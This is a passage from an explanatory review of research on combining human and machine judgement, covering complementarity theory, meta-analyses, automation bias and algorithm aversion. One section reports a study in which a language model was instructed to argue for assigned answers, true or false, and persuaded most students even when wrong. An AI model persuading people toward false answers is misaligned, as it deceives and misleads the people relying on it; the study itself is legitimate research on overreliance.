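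Their own counts suggest a different mechanism. In the four failures, clinicians kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and when that answer was right they kept it about 85% of the time or more. They were still resisting the machine, but too often when it was right. Whatever the psychology, the trap is real arithmetically, because a better machine is right in most disagreements and people therefore need to be more selective about overriding it.

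The comparison is also limited because the machine was simulated in all four failures but only one of the three successes, and no study varied the machine's accuracy while holding everything else constant. The participants were individual clinicians, not teams.

The X-ray readers broke the assumption about shared answers by abandoning 26 answers that the machine agreed with, 16 of them wrongly. They gained much more from settling disagreements than they lost this way. But the nine-point improvement is uncertain because it is based on only 288 judgements.

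### Knowing which kind of case is which

Clinicians could be more selective about when to rely on the machine if they knew which kinds of case it handles badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) work out how much such knowledge must help for the combination to beat both the human and the machine. They divide cases into kinds within which the human and the machine each have a constant error rate. For each kind, the combined error rate is a weighted average of the two.

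In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Unaided doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Patient records come in two equally common kinds, and the doctors sensibly give their own grades a weight of 0.25 on the kind they find harder and 0.75 on the other.

| | Doctors' error | Algorithm's error | Doctors' weight | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
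| *Moderate differences:* first kind | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Second kind | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| *Large differences:* first kind | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctors use the algorithm equally well in both versions, but only the second achieves complementarity, because there the two judges' strengths differ more. When the machine is better on average, the general condition is

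(average human error − average machine error) × average human weight < Cov(human weight, machine error − human error)

The left side is the loss from relying on the weaker judge at all, and the right side, a covariance, is the gain from doing so at the right times. The loss is 0.125 in both versions, while the gain is 0.10 in the first and 0.175 in the second.

Complementarity is therefore impossible if both error rates are the same for every kind of case, if one judge is at least as good on every kind, or if the human's weight never changes. Donahue and colleagues assume that the combined error on each kind of case lies between the human's and the machine's. This assumption rules out the cancelling of errors that makes averaging work, so the last result doesn't contradict the earlier example, in which fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 worked. Their results fit decisions where people choose between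 two answers better than blended estimates.

A combination can beat both judges even if the same cases are hard for both, as long as those cases are much harder for one than for the other. But under these assumptions, a combination that beats both judges will have at least as much error as the unaided human on at least one kind of case. In the successful version above, the error for patients of the second kind is 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the doctors alone. If the kinds correspond to groups of people, the combination improves average accuracy but judges one group less accurately than the human alone would.

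### Why stated confidence is not enough

An employer without data on kinds of case might ask each judge how sure it is. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that this gives no guarantee, even if every judge is perfectly calibrated, meaning that of all the applicants to whom a judge gives an 80% chance of success, 80% succeed. In their model, a fixed rule turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them, taking a majority vote or following the most confident judge.

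A rule is called reliable if it is never less accurate than the *worst* judge, whatever the mix of cases. According to one theorem, every reliable rule in effect always follows the same judge, except that it may switch to another judge who is completely certain, since a calibrated judge who gives a probability of 0% or 100% is always right.

The construction behind their proof translates into a small example with 34 applicants. The rule averages the two probabilities and predicts success above 50%.

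| Applicants | Human | Machine | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 60% | All fail |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | 90% | All succeed |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 70% | All succeed |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 60% | All fail |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | 90% | All succeed |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 70% | All succeed |

Both judges are calibrated. Of the fifteen applicants to whom the human gives 80%, twelve succeed, and of the five to whom the human gives 40%, two succeed. The same is true of the machine. Each judge alone gets 29 of the 34 applicants right. The average gets 28, because it passes all six applicants who received 80% from one judge and 40% from the other. Every applicant with that pair of probabilities fails, even though each judge's probabilities are accurate on their own. An employer with records of both judges' probabilities and the later outcomes could see this pattern and get all 34 right.

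The theorem shows that a rule which ignores how the judges' answers relate to each other and to the truth will fail in some cases, not that averaging usually fails. Peng and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this failure, which are to have judges whose errors are independent or to use data on how the judges perform jointly. They favour the data because nobody can guarantee that a human and a machine are independent. The result also depends on scoring each decision as right or wrong. Under squared error, averaging probabilities never does worse than the worst judge.

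Joint data are scarce when a model is new or the task is unusual. A scientist can cheaply collect a language model's forecasts for a hundred experiments and see how often they match her own, but must run the experiments to learn which forecasts were right. Byun and Wilder analyse this situation for numerical predictions. They ask when someone can use the machine and be sure of doing no worse than alone, given only a lower limit on how closely the machine tracks the truth. The condition is

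γ < δ × s

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the human's errors and the machine's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the machine's predictions and the truth, and s is the share of the variation in the human's predictions that is error. If the errors are unrelated or tend to offset each other, any positive δ is enough. If they go the same way, the guarantee requires a better machine or a worse human, and the case for using the machine begins to resemble the case for replacing the person. For someone who knows the machine's quality exactly, nearly any new information in its predictions is useful.

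### The broken leg

Even complete records of past cases leave out what is new about the present one. In a standard example from the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. A clinician who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The broken leg is private information here because the clinician knows about it and the formula's inputs don't include it.

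Broken legs make complementarity possible but do not guarantee it, because people also see exceptions that are not there. Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases. A clinician spots four real exceptions, where the machine is wrong, and imagines ten more among cases where it is right at its usual rate. Overriding the machine in all fourteen corrects the four real exceptions and, by luck, two of the imagined ones, but makes eight right answers wrong, so accuracy falls to 78%. Overriding the machine on an imagined exception loses 0.6 of a right answer on average, so the four real ones can offset at most six. Human Correction is the general requirement that real exceptions outweigh imagined ones. Meehl doubted that mental health professionals often have evidence as clear as a broken leg.

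In a group, the person who knows about the leg also has to mention it. If they don't, as often happens with unshared facts in a hidden profile, the panel may follow the algorithm even though one member had good reason not to.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Private information is most valuable when the other judge's evidence is entirely separate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because the disease is so rare. Two flags raise the probability to 83.1% if they rest on separate evidence.

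If both flags come from the same feature of the same X-ray, the second adds no information and the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the second flag as independent confirmation will put the probability at 83.1%. Treating two sources as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher reports finding that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and an AI system's.

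Counting the same fact twice can make a person less accurate than they would be without advice. Suppose a manager estimates an applicant's future performance by averaging four equally noisy facts, which gives an error variance one quarter that of a single fact. A machine then offers an estimate based on two facts. If the manager already knew both, combining the estimates gives those facts double weight and raises the error variance by 11%. If one of the two is new, the variance falls by 11%, even though the manager still counts the other one twice.

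In the model, λ is the share of the machine's evidence that the human already has. The person knows how precise the machine is but does not notice the overlap. Precision is the inverse of error variance: τ_H for the human, τ_M for the machine and τ_0 for what anyone would know before seeing either. The expected squared error of the person using the machine is

1/T + 2λτ_M/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_M

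The first term is what the person thinks the error is, and the second is the penalty for overlap. If λ is below one half, the machine's advice always helps. Above one half, it helps only if τ_M exceeds (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1), so a weak machine does harm. Complementarity also requires that the machine not be so good that the person spoils its answers. When the human's precision equals that of the prior knowledge, the formulas give these ranges:

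| Overlap (λ) | Effect of a weak machine | Machine precision at which the combination beats both |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Helps | Up to 1.55 times the human's |
| 67% | Harms | 0.68 to 1.10 times the human's |
| 85% | Harms | None |

With these values, complementarity disappears once the overlap reaches 75%. A person who correctly accounted for the overlap would never do worse with the machine than without it.

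Amin and colleagues conclude that if machines keep improving and people do not learn to use them better, the machine alone will eventually outperform the combination. That follows from the model, but the model holds the person's mistake constant and assumes that better machines draw more evidence from the same pool. A machine with access to new kinds of evidence would have a lower λ. They recommend training machines to predict what people miss, even though this may not improve scores on a standard accuracy test. The university's press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, adds that a little distrust of the machine can offset correlation neglect, because the person then gives less weight to evidence they have already used.

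The model includes only one person, and a panel can repeat the mistake among its members. Suppose the members' errors correlate at 0.5 and an equally accurate algorithm makes errors unrelated to theirs. If every member moves halfway towards the algorithm's estimate, the correlation between members' errors rises to 0.75. Each member is now more accurate, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, and a chair who treats each member's estimate as independent confirmation will be too confident.

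## How often does a combination beat both in experiments?

On average, people working with a machine judge better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the machine alone. Results vary widely, and the combination beats both in roughly two in five experimental comparisons. Nearly all of this evidence comes from individuals rather than groups.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with simple formulas decades before modern AI, and one early test involved a group. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a study that Wittman published in 1941. Psychiatric staff at a diagnostic conference predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman predicted the same thing using a 30-item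 scale that included how long the illness had lasted.

| Outcome of treatment | Staff correct | Scale correct | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slight improvement | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Improvement | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Great improvement | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Full remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |
| All patients | 45% | 81% | 343 |

The scale predicted outcomes much better than the staff did, even though a staff meeting also rated the outcomes, which probably favoured the staff's predictions. But most of the scale's items called for clinical judgement, including subtle judgements about a patient's character. Clinicians observed and interpreted the patients, and the formula combined what they reported.

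By 1954, when Meehl reviewed the field, there were about 20 such comparisons. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, after a later correction changed one apparent win for the experts to a tie. Extra information seldom helped the experts much. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high school record predicted women's grades about as accurately as the counsellors did, and men's grades more accurately.

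Grove and Meehl also report a much larger count, covering 136 studies on health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A result counted as clear if the gap was at least as large as 60% correct against 50%. Most of the studies gave the experts more information than the formula, and none gave the formula more. The experts' training and experience made little difference. When the two are about equal, the formula tends to be the better choice because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

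*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of this meta-analysis, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2025 meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 judgements, where scores from risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement did.

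### When experts could adjust the formula

These studies compare humans alone with machines alone, so they don't show how well the two would do together. Clinicians often made this objection, saying they used both methods. Grove and Meehl replied that the methods often disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant.

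That is true of yes-or-no decisions, but a school could average two predictions of an applicant's grades. It also leaves open whether experts can tell which of the formula's answers to reject. If they can, the formula with an expert's veto should beat the formula alone.

Many tools that score an offender's risk of reoffending let the assessor change the resulting risk level, which is called an override. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight such tools. It measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. Random guessing would score 0.5.

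For offenders whose risk level an assessor changed, the AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after. The assessors therefore removed nearly half of the tool's advantage over chance in the cases where they thought they could improve on it. In terms of Meehl's broken-leg example, they acted on too many exceptions that were not real.

A prediction can change the outcome. An officer who raises a risk level may also supervise the person more closely. If that prevents an offence, a sound override will look like a mistake. This could account for part of the drop, but the data contain no evidence that overrides improved accuracy.

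### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, the machine alone and the combination. They found 74 qualifying papers among 5,126 published between January 2020 and June 2023. These papers described 106 experiments and gave 370 effect sizes, since many experiments tested several conditions or measures.

To average the results of such different experiments, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, the combination scored 14 points above people alone and 4 points below the algorithm. If participants' individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, g would be about +1.4 for augmentation and −0.4 for complementarity. In the bird task, people alone did better than the algorithm,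 and the combination beat them by 9 points, so on the same assumption g would be +0.9 for both.

| Combination compared with | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Machine alone | 370 | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where humans were better | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
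| The better of the two, where the machine was better | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, on decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with a machine did better than about 74% of people without one. That figure may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing augmentation were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for complementarity.

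Averaged across experiments, the combination can beat the humans, and perhaps the machine too, yet still lose to whichever of the two is better in each experiment, because the better one varies. An employer who doesn't know whether the panel or the algorithm is more accurate might therefore combine them to guard against choosing the worse one. Testing both on past applicants and then using the more accurate one would usually be wiser.

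The results depended most on whether the human or the machine was better alone. Complementarity was harder to achieve when the machine was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. A simpler explanation is that a better machine leaves people fewer chances to overrule it correctly. Augmentation was easier when the machine was better, with a gain over humans alone of g = 0.74, compared with 0.40 when humans were better.

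The second difference was between decision tasks, where participants chose from a set of options or gave a number, and creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues think combinations did better on creation tasks because these mix insight, which people can supply, with routine filling-in, which a machine can do. The gap between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, so the evidence shows only that combinations did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks.

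Some features that designers care about made no significant difference, including whether the machine's output came with an explanation or a confidence level, and whether the participants were experts.

### The 2026 update on generative AI

Most of the machines in those experiments were older predictive models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and automated nearly all of it. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 models searched for papers, screened abstracts, read full texts and extracted the numbers, following rules the researchers had registered in advance. The agents also follow citations to and from every paper they accept, and the process reruns on a schedule, so the results change as new studies appear.

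In the release of October 26, 2026, the agents started from 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and accepted 420 papers, which gave 1,955 effect sizes. On average, the combination did better than humans alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of humans alone and machines alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

The second figure rests on far less evidence. This time a paper qualified if it measured the humans alone and the combination, and only 54 of the 451 experiments, with 171 effect sizes, also tested the machine alone. Those 54 may be unusual, because machines are easiest to score on questions with known answers, and current machines may also do best on such questions. Without eight outlying experiments, the estimate shrinks to −0.20, close to the 2024 figure, but remains statistically significant.

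Using AI agents to screen papers and extract data also adds a risk of error. A second agent, built on a model from a different company, Anthropic, rechecked 30 random papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves. These samples are small enough to miss errors. If one paper in twenty contained an extraction error, a sample of 30 would include none of those papers about one time in five. However, the agents' errors could turn a real gain into an average loss only if they mostly ran in one direction.

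In the 2024 collection, more than 95% of the systems gave a person the machine's output and left the final decision to the person. Only three experiments divided the labour by assigning different parts of the task to the human and the machine in advance.

| Task | Who did what | Humans alone | Machine alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing patients | Therapists corrected the machine's analysis of a patient's features, then the machine gave the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
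| Classifying images | The machine kept the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and people did the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts | The machine wrote a draft and a person edited it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

Two of the three achieved complementarity, but the average g was 0.22 with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion. In the 2026 data, Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with some division of labour had significantly better results when the combination was compared with humans alone (p = 0.005) and with the better of human or machine alone (p = 0.031).

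This is still a lead for further research. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so some differences will look significant by chance. Researchers also choose how to divide the work, and may do so mainly on tasks that split neatly. An experiment that randomly assigned divided and undivided versions of the same task would provide stronger evidence than another average across studies. Splitting a task is also not enough by itself. In the summarising example, people wrote better summaries than the machine, so starting them from its draft gave the weaker partner the more important job.

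### Did participants have a chance to learn?

To know when to trust a machine, people must be able to find out when it is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis could learn this. Mostly they could not. Only 10 of the studies gave outcome feedback, which tells participants the right answer as they go along. The typical participant had no practice, made 30 judgements in a single session and left without learning how many were right.

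Berger and colleagues then estimated how the combination compared with the better of the two, with and without feedback. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges that have a 95% probability under their statistical model.

| Experiments | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Machine explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
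| Machine gave no explanation | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Across all the studies, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. The data are only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it makes none. In studies where the machine explained its output, the ratio is 21. A plausible reason is that feedback lets people test the explanations. Suppose an algorithm highlights the words that led it to call a hotel review fake. Someone who is told the right answer after each review may notice that the algorithm is often wrong when it highlights the hotel's name. Without feedback, the same highlighting may only make the advice more persuasive.

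This could also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect of explanations in 2024, since explanations may have helped some participants and misled others. But the favourable estimate, 0.30, comes from just 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes moderate losses. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues checked the other features recorded in the 2024 analysis one at a time, but they could not check unrecorded features.

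The studies may also understate what people can learn, because most report one average over the whole session. A participant who trusts the machine uncritically for twenty cases, then learns when to trust it for the next ten, will have a mediocre average. Berger and colleagues obtained case-by-case data from three studies and found that participants came to rely more on a better-performing machine over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

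In many real decisions, people get poor feedback on their judgments. A hiring panel waits a year to learn how an appointment turned out. It never learns how the rejected candidates would have done, so it can't find out whether it was wrong to overrule the algorithm and reject its top candidate. An experiment that gives the right answer after every case is therefore a better guide to reading X-rays, when follow-up tests are prompt, than to hiring.

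### How much a negative average can show

Effects vary widely around the average of −0.23. In the 2024 data, the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 1.09, nearly five times the average's magnitude. If they follow a bell curve, about 42% are above zero, and the middle 95% run from roughly −2.4 to 1.9. By simple count, the combination beat the better of the two in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%) on decision tasks scored by accuracy. That count includes trivially small wins, and it gives some papers much more influence than others, since a single image-classification study supplied 48 of the 370 effect sizes.

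An employer therefore learns little about any particular system from the overall average. The result for cases where the machine is stronger than the people is more informative, because the employer can find out whether the algorithm outperforms the panel. If it does, the employer needs evidence that combining the two works better than using the algorithm alone.

Part of the shortfall may come from comparing the combination with whichever of the two scored higher. Suppose the humans and the machine each have a true accuracy of 75%, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The higher of the two measurements will then average about 76%, because it is the one that benefited more from chance. A combination with a true accuracy of 75.5% would beat both but would, on average, appear to fall short. This bias shrinks as the gap between human and machine grows, so it can't explain the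 large losses where the machine is far more accurate.

The settings were also artificial. Berger and colleagues classified all 370 conditions as laboratory or online studies rather than routine practice, and participants in every one had a single task. An online participant who sees the same photograph as the algorithm has no extra information to contribute, whereas a doctor may know something about the patient that is missing from the records. Experiments of this kind could therefore underrate experts, but the override studies give reason for doubt. Those assessors dealt with real offenders and could draw on facts outside the tool, yet they still made its predictions worse.

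Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, including a person who catches rare but disastrous errors may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy. Most of the experiments scored every error alike, so they could not detect this benefit.

The main limitation for group decisions is that Vaccaro and colleagues used the individual as their unit of analysis in 2024. Neither the gain over humans alone nor the loss against the better of human and machine can be applied directly to a panel. Suppose three panel members are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. Their majority vote is right about 78% of the time. Machine advice then raises each member to 75%, but all three are now wrong about the same applicants as the machine, so their majority vote is also right only 75% of the time. An experiment on individuals would show a gain of five points,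 even though the panel became about three points less accurate.

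## Why do people follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

People tend to follow wrong advice when checking it would take attention or knowledge they don't have. They tend to reject right advice after seeing a machine make mistakes, or when they are too sure of their own judgement. The same person often does both. Most remedies change how often people follow a machine's advice, but don't make them much better at telling when they should. The evidence here comes from individuals, apart from one flight experiment that included two-person crews.

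### When the aid does the watching

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite evidence against it.

The best-known test of both errors is a flight simulation that the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map, which happened 100 times in all.

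Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who checked them could have caught every error.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
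|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 (implied by the total) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance, because students who had it gained 11 correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it failed. But a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so the students, who also had accurate instruments, added less than one correct response to what the aid could do alone.

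These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it flagged 81% of events when it flagged 94%, yet they obeyed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). Handing over responsibility may have caused the errors, or students who had stopped checking may have accurately reported this afterwards.

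*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains such errors by how people divide their attention. Complacency means checking a machine too seldom, and it appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the flight task, the joystick needed constant attention, while participants could apparently leave the gauges until the aid prompted them. Looking away from the target immediately hurt their performance on the joystick task and usually brought no benefit, since about 15 of every 16 instructions were right. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

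A hiring panel with 200 applications to read has a similar reason to skim the ones its algorithm ranks low. Its omission errors would be strong candidates whose applications nobody read properly.

Inattention may not explain every commission error. Skitka points out that a person might not check the gauge, or might check it but give it less weight than the aid. A clearer display would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second.

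### Anchoring, and answers that people cannot check

People with plenty of time can still go wrong if they see the machine's answer first, because of anchoring: they start from the first figure they see and adjust too little. Suppose a panel member would have scored a candidate at 60, but sees the algorithm's score of 80 before reading the file. The member finds reasons to go lower and stops at 72. The member never decided to trust the algorithm, but the 72 now looks like a second opinion that roughly supports it.

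*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a shift of this kind. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's marks. On some scans, the system had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each level had only three readers, so the last result is weak evidence that experts are immune. The readers may also have deliberately weighed the marks as evidence, which would be persuasion rather than anchoring.

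Checking can also fail because the person doesn't know enough to judge the advice. Some answers are easier to check than to produce, such as a route through a maze. But checking a diagnosis can take nearly as much expertise as making one, so the people who most need advice are often the least able to tell whether it is right.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a language model as the adviser in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong.

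In the final conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 82% of students when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy on that question fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after. The researchers chose the question each student was least confident about, so the persuasion rates are higher than they would be for ordinary questions. Across all four experiments, true answers had an advantage in conversation only when people were already very confident in their own position.

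### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists can use their expertise to check advice about mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much this expertise helps. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

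| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers had been interpreting mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years, according to the RSNA press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

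When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference to accuracy, so testing staff only on such cases would not reveal the veterans' advantage. When the suggestion was wrong, the veterans were right more than twice as often as the beginners, though they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Beginners were also more biased by wrong suggestions that made a finding look more worrying than it was. Their average bias score on these was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the veterans.

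The radiologists did not read the same mammograms without suggestions, so some of the errors may reflect hard cases. But the difference in difficulty would have to be implausibly large to explain a drop of 60 points.

The error rate was also high, with 30% of suggestions wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. At that error rate, the table implies an overall accuracy of about 62% for beginners and 71% for veterans. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and readers responded in the same way, the figures would be 77% and 80%. But readers might respond differently because, on Parasuraman and Manzey's account, those who rarely find an error have less reason to keep looking for one.

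### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

But in several of the clinical cases described earlier, other clinicians mostly kept their own first answer when a more accurate machine gave a different one. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and this tendency to reject a machine's advice.

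People's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err is usually called algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

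In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People made a numerical estimate, received advice and then revised their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labelled as coming from other people.

Two differences between the experiments largely reconcile their results. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, whereas Dietvorst's most reluctant participants had. The experiments also compared the algorithm with different alternatives, and a person may prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's but still prefer their own judgement to both.

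The language model experiments support the first explanation. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the model from the start and lost trust when they learned it had been wrong. When the model was right half the time, people sided with it in 77% of disagreements in the first conversation but only 54% in the fourth. In another experiment, people trusted language models more than human advisers (83% against 65%), but whether an adviser had a good or patchy record mattered more for the models. So people trusted the machine more at first, and errors reduced their trust in it more than in human advisers. The human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well than the models.

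In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests other reasons for rejecting good advice. People underestimate accurate systems even when they have seen statistics on their accuracy, just as Skitka's students underestimated theirs without seeing any. People responsible for a decision also want to contribute to it. A hiring panel that always appointed the algorithm's first choice might feel unnecessary, and occasionally overruling the algorithm would give it a purpose, whether or not its decisions improved. The article also argues that people reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a person, which is hard to reconcile with the preference for language models that Jones and colleagues found.

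### Why the right amount of trust is not enough

People need to know when to trust a machine, as well as how much. Suppose a lender disagrees with an algorithm about twelve loan applications, and the algorithm is right about eight of them. The lender follows the algorithm on eight and overrules it on four, thus following it as often as it is right. All twelve decisions are right if the four overruled answers were the algorithm's mistakes, but only four are right if those answers were correct. A lender who chose the four at random would average 6.7 correct decisions, fewer than the eight from always following the algorithm.

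Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, use the same proportions to show how little the rate of following reveals about accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the distinction into a measurement. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the machine's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall in two:

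- **Reliance loss** comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall.
- **Discrimination loss** comes from following it in the wrong cases.

If the loan files contain enough information to identify the algorithm's mistakes, the random lender has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 5.3 decisions.

This helps with a puzzle that Guo and colleagues found in earlier experiments. In several of them, the human-machine team did worse than the machine alone, which suggests that people trusted the machine too little, but most of the team's errors came from accepting wrong advice. People who cannot tell which advice is wrong can make both mistakes, rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice.

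The remedy depends on which loss is larger. People who misjudge the machine's general accuracy may only need to be told what it is, while those who have the clues but don't bother to use them may need an incentive or an interruption. Neither remedy will help if the case contains no clue that the advice is wrong.

### Explanations

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations did not reduce discrimination loss, even though seeing a machine's reasons should help people reject the bad ones. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), the explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations whether they were right or wrong, and the human-machine team performed no better with explanations than without them.

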